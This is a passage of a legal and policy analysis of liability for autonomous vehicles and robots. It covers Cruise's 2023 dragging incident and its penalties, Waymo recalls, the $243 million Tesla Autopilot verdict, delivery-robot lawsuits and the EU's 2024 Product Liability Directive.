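Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. In a rulebook, this would rank "don't move if someone may be under the car" above "clear the road". Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car had not waited for them. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reacting to criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars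 had stopped and blocked streets. Blocked streets are a real problem, but checking under the car is worth blocking one lane for a minute.

Whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her is more disputed. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left about two seconds to request braking in time.

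Koopman points out that the robotaxi had earlier more than doubled its speed, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was walking across its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but he notes that California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to respond when the prediction no longer applied.

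Exponent and Koopman agree about the second movement. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Penalties for the driving and for the reporting

| Date | Response | Legal basis | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's two driverless permits | State rules on unsafe vehicles, unreasonable risk and misrepresentation | Driving and candour |
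| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 units of its driving software | Federal rules on reporting safety defects | Driving |
| 1 December 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission orders Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned; Cruise offers to settle in January | Allegedly incomplete information and misleading public comments | Candour |
| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) fines Cruise $1.5 million | Federal order requiring companies to report automated-car crashes | Candour |
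| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | Candour |

The amount of NHTSA's fine comes from *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024) and is consistent with the two-fine total in CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*. Neither federal fine was for the injury itself, and Cruise would not have owed either if it had reported the dragging fully and at once.

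The lawyers' investigation found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did get a full account on 3 October.

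Internet problems are less likely to explain what Cruise left out of its written reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that NHTSA required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Although Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, it omitted the dragging from the report it filed on 3 October and from another filed ten days after the accident.

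The lawyers, whose clients were Cruise and GM, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. They had interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that their report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Companies settle charges for many reasons, but the admission makes the lawyers' conclusion seem too lenient.

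The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps its promises. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

Regulators have a reason to punish a company more heavily for concealing an injury than for causing it, though this may seem to get the priorities wrong. They depend on companies for most of what they know about driverless cars, and they can't demand a repair or suspend a permit over an event they haven't heard about. Heavy penalties for concealment therefore protect regulators' ability to respond in other ways. The weakness of these penalties is that they encourage companies to be honest about accidents without necessarily encouraging them to have fewer.

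The permit suspension did more to address the driving. The DMV based it on both the car's behaviour and the misrepresentation. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. That exception makes sense for a safety measure, since a safety driver could have stopped the car from moving again. The suspension had no fixed length, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems.

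Koopman thinks Cruise eventually had to stop operating mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, rather than because of the accident itself. He may be right, but the DMV's first ground would have stood even if Cruise had been candid. The consequences were far larger than $2 million in fines. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

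None of these responses paid the injured woman anything. Her compensation depended on a separate claim, which Cruise settled out of court.

### Whether Cruise's repair worked

Cruise changed the software that detects collisions and controls how the car responds. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise and GM owned all the cars, so there were no customers to notify. The recall mattered mainly because it put the defect and the promised repair on the public record.

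It is almost impossible to confirm such a repair on the road. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. As a rule of thumb, if cars drive N miles without such a collision, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three per N miles. Showing that the repaired cars had fewer than one in 10 million miles would therefore take 30 million miles without one, and showing fewer than one in 100 million would take 300 million. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in its history.

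The estimate may have been optimistic. The chance of at least one such accident in five million miles was about 39% if the true rate was one in 10 million miles, but only about 5% if it was one in 100 million. One accident isn't enough to establish the rate, but it makes one in 100 million harder to believe.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless rides, so the repaired software never ran in the conditions in which the original had failed. The only evidence of whether the repair worked is Cruise's own testing, which has much the same limits as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

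The recall's software repair also did not address the car accelerating while the woman was in its lane, or the software losing track of her after the Nissan hit her. Other failures had nothing to do with software. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although remote staff had seen the collision; a bystander called them. Cruise initially classed the accident as minor.

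### Waymo's school buses, floods and closed freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has recalled its robotaxis several times. An outsider could tell more easily whether the repair worked in some recalls than in others.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. The next month, Waymo cars passed a stopped bus with its lights on, and the NTSB opened an investigation, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The repair was probably incomplete, although the January incident could have had a different cause. School buses stop many times a day in front of drivers, parents and children, so people can notice a faulty repair within weeks, whereas nobody could have tested Cruise's repair that way.

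On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles in May. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the company updated its maps to restrict driving in bad weather. Because floods are relatively rare, a dry summer without incidents would be little evidence that the update was enough.

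The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles, nearly all of Waymo's American fleet (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work*, 2026). It followed at least 13 incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area, where cars drove between the cones marking closed lanes.

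The recall notice attributes the behaviour partly to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A ranking of driving rules can create this kind of problem. Suppose a car strictly ranks keeping clear of other vehicles above staying out of closed lanes. If traffic is merging beside it, driving between the cones may slightly lower the risk of touching another car, so it would enter the closed lane, where workers may be standing. The notice gives failure to recognise the construction zone as another possible cause. The two causes need different repairs, because better recognition won't help a car that already recognises the closed lane but gives staying out of it too low a priority.

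One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his Waymo car sped up as it approached construction signs and lights, and that police chased it. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each, but he wasn't sure he would use them.

Waymo had restricted its cars' freeway driving in May, but the recall did not take them off other roads. News reports differ on whether a permanent repair was ready by the time of the recall. Motor1 describes one as still in development, while Geo.tv reports that Waymo had updated the software.

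The freeway restriction was crude, but it had an advantage over new code because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, and anyone can check whether it is staying off. When a fault could kill someone, a company should first restrict where its cars drive, then lift the restriction only after the software has passed its tests. Waymo roughly followed that order.

### What an update can and cannot do

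A major advantage of software remedies is that a robotaxi company can apply them to every car it owns, often without bringing any of them to a garage. By contrast, a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving, and owners of ordinary cars may ignore a recall for years.

A bad update can spread just as widely. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 units of its software because cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). There is no evidence that the earlier repair caused this. Uber also delayed its cars' emergency stops to avoid unnecessary braking, since braking to protect people in front of a car can endanger those behind it. Similarly, a repair that makes cars stay still after more collisions will leave more of them standing in traffic.

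A company could make its cars pass a replay of the Cruise accident by never letting them move after a crash. A better test would vary the pedestrian's position and include crashes after which the car should clear the road. It would work best if an outsider chose the cases and kept them secret from the company until the software was finished, so that engineers could not tune the repair to the test.

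A recall doesn't require anyone outside the company to run a test like this before the update goes out. A regulator that controls the permit can require one. The DMV could refuse to let Cruise's driverless cars return until it was satisfied, and it could have made independent tests a condition.

### Citations, permits and federal oversight

California's traffic citations were designed for human drivers, so police had nobody to cite when a driverless car made an illegal turn. In 2024, the state passed Assembly Bill 1777, which since 1 July 2026 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when a car appears to break a traffic law while driving itself. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice does not come with a fine, but the company must report it to the DMV, which controls the company's permits.

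Sending the notices to the permit authority is sensible because a single violation is weak evidence of a software fault. One car driving between cones could be a fluke, but seven cars doing so in a month suggest a fault in the software they share. Lemley and Casey made the same point about how much room a car leaves for a cyclist.

The DMV will still have to decide how many notices justify action against a company's permit. Violations per mile are a fairer measure than the total. A human driver who committed 13 such offences in two months would probably lose his licence, and cars with the same software are in some ways a single driver, but that driver covers the mileage of thousands of cars. Still, a low rate shouldn't excuse a known fault. Once a company has received several notices about the same mistake, it can no longer claim the mistake was unforeseeable, and its permit should depend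 on how quickly it responds.

States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, while the federal regulator, NHTSA, oversees vehicle safety. NHTSA relies mostly on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and can fine companies that break the rules. It doesn't approve driving software before a company uses it.

In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the reporting order that Cruise had violated, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Extra time may make first reports more accurate, but it would have done little to prevent Cruise's omission, because staff knew about the dragging before they filed the first report and left it out again ten days later.

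NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 accident in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. If that is right, the emergency braking worked well, and investigators should ask whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school with parked cars blocking the view.

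## Damages in American courts: Tesla and earlier robot cases

In the United States, someone injured by a robot usually has to sue for damages or accept a settlement. Uber and Cruise both settled, so no jury decided what they owed. Tesla went to trial over a death involving its Autopilot software and lost.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025.

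Autopilot steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2019, Autopilot did not stop for stop signs. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Angulo and the estate of Benavides had to show that the car had a defective design or inadequate warnings, and that this caused the injuries. Florida courts use two tests for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. A driver's carelessness does not automatically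 defeat either claim, because it is often foreseeable.

The plaintiffs named three missing features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road. A camera would have checked that he was watching the road. Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane might have stopped the car before it reached the SUV.

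The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end crash. Uber had the same worry when it delayed its test cars' emergency braking.

This makes the braking claim the weakest of the three, especially since most drivers expect a car to obey the accelerator. The geofencing claim is much stronger. Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention, so a reasonable alternative existed even if few cars had it. The Chamber says the plaintiffs identified no car of the time that would have prevented the crash, and a Cadillac would not have overridden McGee's accelerator either. But if Autopilot had been unavailable on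 that road, he would have known that the car was not steering itself and might have left the phone on the floor.

McGee's beliefs about Autopilot therefore matter. The plaintiffs maintain that he was misled about its safety, as Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Tesla objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about the software, but the judge overruled the objection, according to Electrek (2026). If a company's advertising leads people to expect more than the product can do, it is reasonable for a jury to hear about it.

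### How $329 million became $243 million

Some reports put the verdict at $329 million and others at $243 million. The larger figure includes McGee's share of the compensation, which Tesla does not have to pay. The table, in millions of dollars, works backwards from Tesla's 33% share.

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.1 | 70.0 | 129.1 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.6 | 46.9 | 86.5 |
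| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. If the verdict survives, they would therefore receive Tesla's $243 million plus whatever McGee agreed to pay, rather than $329 million.

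Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, not to compensate for a loss. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. They work much like a fine, except that a jury sets the amount and the plaintiffs receive the money. The $200 million in punitive damages awarded against Tesla is 100 times the combined total of the two federal fines that Cruise paid for concealing what its robotaxi had done.

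The Chamber argues that Florida law bars punitive damages when a product complies with industry standards. It also calls the punitive award excessive, at nearly five times the compensation Tesla owes. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

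The effect of that limit depends on whether the court triples Tesla's share of the compensation or the full amount. Tripling Tesla's share gives about $128 million, which would cut the punitive award by $72 million, while tripling the full amount gives $387 million, which would not reduce the award. Tesla's share seems the fairer measure because the jury attributed most of the harm to someone else.

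In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 November 2026 it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

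### What changes when there is no driver

Autopilot is driver assistance, so the case is only a partial guide to autonomous robots. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. A robotaxi's maker has no driver to share liability with, although another road user may be at fault, as the Nissan driver was in the Cruise accident. The claim about monitoring the driver also wouldn't apply to a robotaxi without one.

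The geofencing claim and the argument about advertising both apply well to other robots. A company that sells a robot for pavements but lets it cross six-lane roads faces the same question of why it did not restrict where the robot could go. But nobody asked the Florida jury to judge a choice the software had made between two harms, such as which vehicle to hit, so the verdict gives little idea of how a jury would treat a ranked set of driving rules.

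A jury verdict also sets no precedent. A ruling by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, but the court would be applying Florida law, and courts in other states could decide differently.

### A factory robot in 1979

American juries awarded damages for deaths caused by robots long before machine learning became common. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts that an automated retrieval system should have brought down. One of the system's transfer vehicles, which weighed a ton, struck him from behind and killed him. He is usually described as the first person killed by a robot.

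His family sued the manufacturer, Litton Industries. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees and their families from suing the employer, so the maker of a machine is often the only company they can sue. The family alleged that Litton had negligently designed and made the system and had failed to warn of the danger of working inside it. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

The jury could ask whether a machine that moved heavy loads through a space people might enter should have had better safeguards, just as it could for a conveyor belt. It did not need to decide what the robot knew or intended.

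Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the common view that robots will pose serious problems for negligence and design-defect law. His title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it. The Williams case supports his view, at least for machines that behave as they were built to.

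### The delivery robot at Arizona State University

Trudy Perez's pending suit against Starship over her fall in 2023 may test how much a company has to supervise a delivery robot. She alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed into her lower leg. Her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). The officer at the scene recorded a cut on her arm.

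Accounts differ on what happened next. According to the police report quoted by 404 Media, the robot began to drive away, then reversed again and headed towards her as she lay on the ground. Carey (2026), in *Can You Believe It?*, reports that it hit her a second time. Starship gave police the robot's video, which may show whether it did. Starship also asked for Perez's contact details to send her its insurance information and promo codes for its food deliveries.

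Starship blames Perez, her earlier health problems and a third party, according to Carey. Blaming the injured person is a common defence, and Avride, another delivery-robot company, responded similarly to a cyclist who sued over a collision in Austin, KUSJ-FM reports. If Perez's account is right, it is not obvious what she did wrong, since a pedestrian has little reason to expect a robot that has just passed her to come back. The argument about her earlier health problems could matter more, because the spinal fracture was diagnosed later and probably accounts for much of her claim.

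Perez's claim against the robot's remote operator raises the question of how closely anyone had to watch the robot. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* requires a human agent who is "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the device. This is looser than Fox 10 Phoenix's description of the law as requiring someone who "actively monitors" the robot. Starship could argue that an employee who was able to take over satisfies the statute even if she was looking at another robot at the time.

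Perez has some replies. The act that introduced these rules, the Arizona Legislature's *Personal delivery devices* (2020), defines the robots as operating "with the remote support and supervision of a human", which suggests more than a person on call. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* also requires the robots to yield to pedestrians, and the law treats the company as the operator when deciding whether a robot obeyed traffic rules. If the robot failed to yield, it would not matter for that purpose whether software or an employee was steering. But the law treats the company this way only for traffic rules, so it does not settle who owes damages.

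The Arizona Legislature's *28-1228. Insurance* requires the company to have at least $100,000 of general liability insurance. Carey wrongly gives the figure as $10,000. Even $100,000 could fall well short of the cost of a spinal fracture. The Florida jury valued Angulo's injuries, which were no doubt much worse, at $70 million. A large company can pay the difference itself, but a start-up with few assets might not be able to.

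The case should reach court in early 2027. Mehr News Agency's *روبات حمل مرسوله یک پیرزن را به زمین انداخت*, a Persian report citing *The Independent*, says a jury will consider it then, while Kurir reports a first hearing in February.

### A robot that changes after it is sold

Casey's confidence is harder to share when a robot's behaviour changes in its owner's home. Suppose a family buys a humanoid that pulls doors gently when it leaves the factory but keeps learning from its chores. A kitchen cupboard sticks, and over several weeks the robot learns to pull the door harder. One evening it yanks the door open and breaks a visitor's wrist.

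To prove a manufacturing defect, the visitor must show that this particular robot departed from its intended design. That would be easy if its wrist sensor had faulty wiring, but this robot learned from experience, as its makers intended. She has a better argument if their specification set a maximum pulling force and the robot exceeded it. She would normally still have to show that the defect existed when the robot left the seller, and at that point its pulling force was within the limit.

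A design-defect claim largely avoids the timing problem, because the robot was already capable of learning dangerous habits when the company sold it. The visitor could propose an alternative design with a limit on force that learning cannot change. In an invented example, the limit adds $300 to each robot's lifetime cost and cuts the chance of such an injury from 1% to 0.1%. If an injury costs $100,000, the limit reduces injury costs by an average of $900 per robot, so the company would struggle to justify leaving it out.

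This test is a weighted trade-off. If the limit cost $3,000, a jury making the same calculation might excuse the company for leaving it out, but a designer who strictly ranked people's safety above money would still install it. A company can therefore pass the risk-utility test with a robot that breaks the company's promise to put safety first. That promise might then count against the company under the consumer-expectations test. Few people have owned a humanoid, so their expectations will come mostly from advertising. A company that films its robot playing with toddlers would have little basis for blaming buyers who let it near their own children.

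A warning claim concerns dangers the company should have told people about. "This robot may learn new behaviour" is accurate, but people can't do much in response. A company that collects data from its robots could send a more useful warning, telling the family that their robot had started pulling doors harder and that people should stand clear. Many American states recognise some duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. But the visitor would probably never see a message on the owner's phone, so a warning is a poor substitute for limiting the robot's force when doing so costs little.

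Software updates complicate Florida's rule about the state of the art at the time of manufacture. If a company sells a robot in 2027 and changes its software in 2029, the rule could be read to mean that 2027 standards apply to the new software. It would make more sense to treat the update as a new design, since engineers chose it with the knowledge they had in 2029. Although no engineer chose the habit the robot picked up at the cupboard, someone decided to let it keep learning after the sale.

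Matthias doubted that anyone could justly be blamed for what his galloping toy had learned. A design-defect claim can still get the injured child compensated, because it depends on whether the product should have been able to learn that behaviour, not on whether anyone is to blame. The claim still needs evidence, and if the humanoid has kept learning since the accident, the version that broke the visitor's wrist may no longer exist. Robots like this should therefore save a copy of their software and settings after an injury.

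### Are damages worth the wait?

The Florida verdict would pay the plaintiffs far more than most insurance schemes would, but it came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. Perez's case will have taken more than three years to reach a courtroom. An injured passenger on the Tallinn bus, by contrast, can claim from the bus's insurer without proving that anything was defective.

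A design-defect claim usually needs expert witnesses, who may have to examine the software and make the case for an alternative design. A lawyer paid from the winnings will rarely take on such a claim for someone with a sprained ankle, so many injured people would not be able to pursue one.

Settling is quicker, and Tesla could have settled this case for $60 million, according to Electrek. If Tesla expected to pay $243 million after losing, refusing made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about one in four. This estimate leaves out legal costs and the effect of a public defeat on other cases. Electrek counts dozens of similar cases, so a company in Tesla's position has a strong reason to settle quietly.

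Confidential settlements help victims who need money soon, but they can hide a recurring fault. If ten families settle over the same fault and none may discuss it, the eleventh has to discover it again. If a lawsuit continues, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, and a trial makes some of them public. Companies may resist these demands. In a separate Florida case that does not involve Autopilot, a family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of crash-related tests, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

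The two sides in the Tesla appeal disagree most sharply about deterrence. The Chamber calls liability for obvious human error an "innovation tax" and says companies will drop safety features for fear of being sued. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, as Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

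The Chamber has a point. Suppose a feature prevents ten deaths a year and causes one. A company that pays for the one death and gets no credit for preventing the ten might remove the feature, and nine more people would die each year. But the argument is strongest when the only alternative to the feature as sold is no feature. If geofencing would have kept most of the benefit and prevented the death the feature caused, liability gives the company a reason to add it.

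The $243 million award was less than an average day's sales for Tesla, which had revenue of nearly $98 billion in 2024. An award that size could put a start-up that makes home humanoids out of business, and anyone its robots injured afterwards might have nobody to sue.

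## European and British laws that fix responsibility in advance

If a home robot learns to pull doors too hard after it leaves the factory and then breaks a visitor's wrist, the visitor would struggle to prove a manufacturing defect under American law. To remove that obstacle in the European Union, the European Parliament and Council replaced the EU's 1985 product liability rules with the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

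The Directive keeps the restricted form of strict liability usual in product law, so a victim must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The main changes concern how long a manufacturer is liable for its product and how much a victim has to find out by herself.

### Software, updates and learning

The Directive now treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a distant server. A company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer, so a victim can sue the maker of the robot's vision program as well as the maker of the robot. The Directive exempts free, open-source software that people share outside any business. If a robot company builds such a program into its machine, the company, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for the program's defects.

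A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates, so it will remain responsible for most internet-connected robots for years. The preamble applies the same principle to machine learning. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

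One weakness of the Directive is that a manufacturer could end its control over its robots by giving up the ability to update them. The Directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, so a manufacturer worried about old robots might cut off updates just when the robots most need repairs. It would still be liable for defects present from the start, which for a learning robot may include having no limit on what it can learn.

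The Directive treats repairs more sensibly. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better version or an update came out later. It must consider any recall, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective. Without these rules, a company in Starship's position after the Tallinn crash might hesitate to improve its software for fear of admitting liability.

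Another provision affects robots that defend people. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm. A company that sells a robot as a bodyguard could face a claim if the robot fails to intervene in a stabbing, whereas the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner probably could not.

### A broken wrist, from claim to judgment

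Suppose the humanoid that learned to pull doors too hard belongs to a family in Munich. They bought it from an American manufacturer in March 2027, and in March 2030 it breaks the visitor's wrist while opening a sticking cupboard. The visitor has no contract with anyone, but anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation.

She can sue the manufacturer and, because it is outside the EU, also the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is no importer or representative, she can sue the firm that stored and dispatched the robot. When several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves.

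Next, she must give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A medical report and a video of the robot wrenching at the cupboard might suffice. If she asks, the court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as how hard the robot pulled and whether it had hurt anyone else. The company may have to compile this from raw data and explain it in a form she can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets.

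According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to go further than the Directive requires by ordering third parties to disclose evidence. These include suppliers, software providers and the authorities that monitor product safety. To protect secrets such as source code, a court can appoint an expert to assess what must stay confidential. During that assessment, only the lawyers on the other side can see the material.

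The visitor still has to show that the robot was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the robot's foreseeable uses and the effect of its ability to learn. A warning can't make an otherwise defective robot safe. Five presumptions may help her, but the manufacturer can try to rebut each one.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
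|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
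| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. Pulling a door too hard is less obvious, because the family had asked the robot to open it. If the habit comes from a neural network, the last presumption may help her more, because she would only have to show that a defect is likely, not explain how the network works. If her evidence made a defect 60% likely, she would lose in a court that required a high degree of probability, but with the presumption she could win unless the manufacturer rebutted it.

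The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the habit developed after the sale, since it could still update the robot. It could argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the robot was within its control. This defence depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that this robot would learn to wrench at this cupboard, but a company could hardly claim in 2030 that the general danger was undiscoverable, because in 2004 Matthias had already described a learning robot that injures a child. The broader description is better, because the manufacturer could have limited the robot's force without predicting which door would stick.

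The defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what was standard in the industry, so the manufacturer would need to show more than that its rivals also sold robots without force limits. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument for Tesla. A manufacturer also has a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect. A carmaker might try to use this defence if Germany's ban on weighing personal features made its software less safe.

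The court may reduce the visitor's compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because the family was careless, even if they ignored a message telling people to stand clear. In the Florida case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. Under the Directive, the plaintiffs could have claimed all $129.1 million from Tesla, assuming that the court found a defect and valued their injuries the same way. Tesla would then have had to seek the driver's share from him. The Directive provides only for compensation, so the plaintiffs could not have claimed the $200 million in punitive damages under it.

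The visitor can recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain to the extent that German law allows it. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Her right normally expires in March 2037, ten years after the robot went on the market. If an update or the robot's own learning changed it substantially, the ten years start again.

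States must publish final judgments by their appeal courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. This should help the next family find out about a recurring fault, although a confidential settlement would still hide it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The new rules cover only products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text gave a date one day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction has moved it. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years.

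The robot in the Tallinn crash therefore falls under the old rules. A later update could bring similar robots under the new ones, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as reaching the market at the time of the modification. If a company gives its 2024 delivery robots new abilities in 2028, an injured pedestrian could argue that the new rules apply.

By the summer of 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia. Reed Smith's count looks more reliable because it gives the date and number of Lithuania's act. Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four countries. Estonia expected a proposal to reach its parliament in September. Ireland had not published a draft by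 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

Victims generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there has to rely on the old law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She may also be able to claim damages from the state for its delay.

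The Directive is meant to make the rules nearly uniform, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let manufacturers use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the Directive allows it to do. Finland and Sweden also propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for when proof is too difficult. That would help victims, but Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly allow it.

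### The directive that the Commission withdrew

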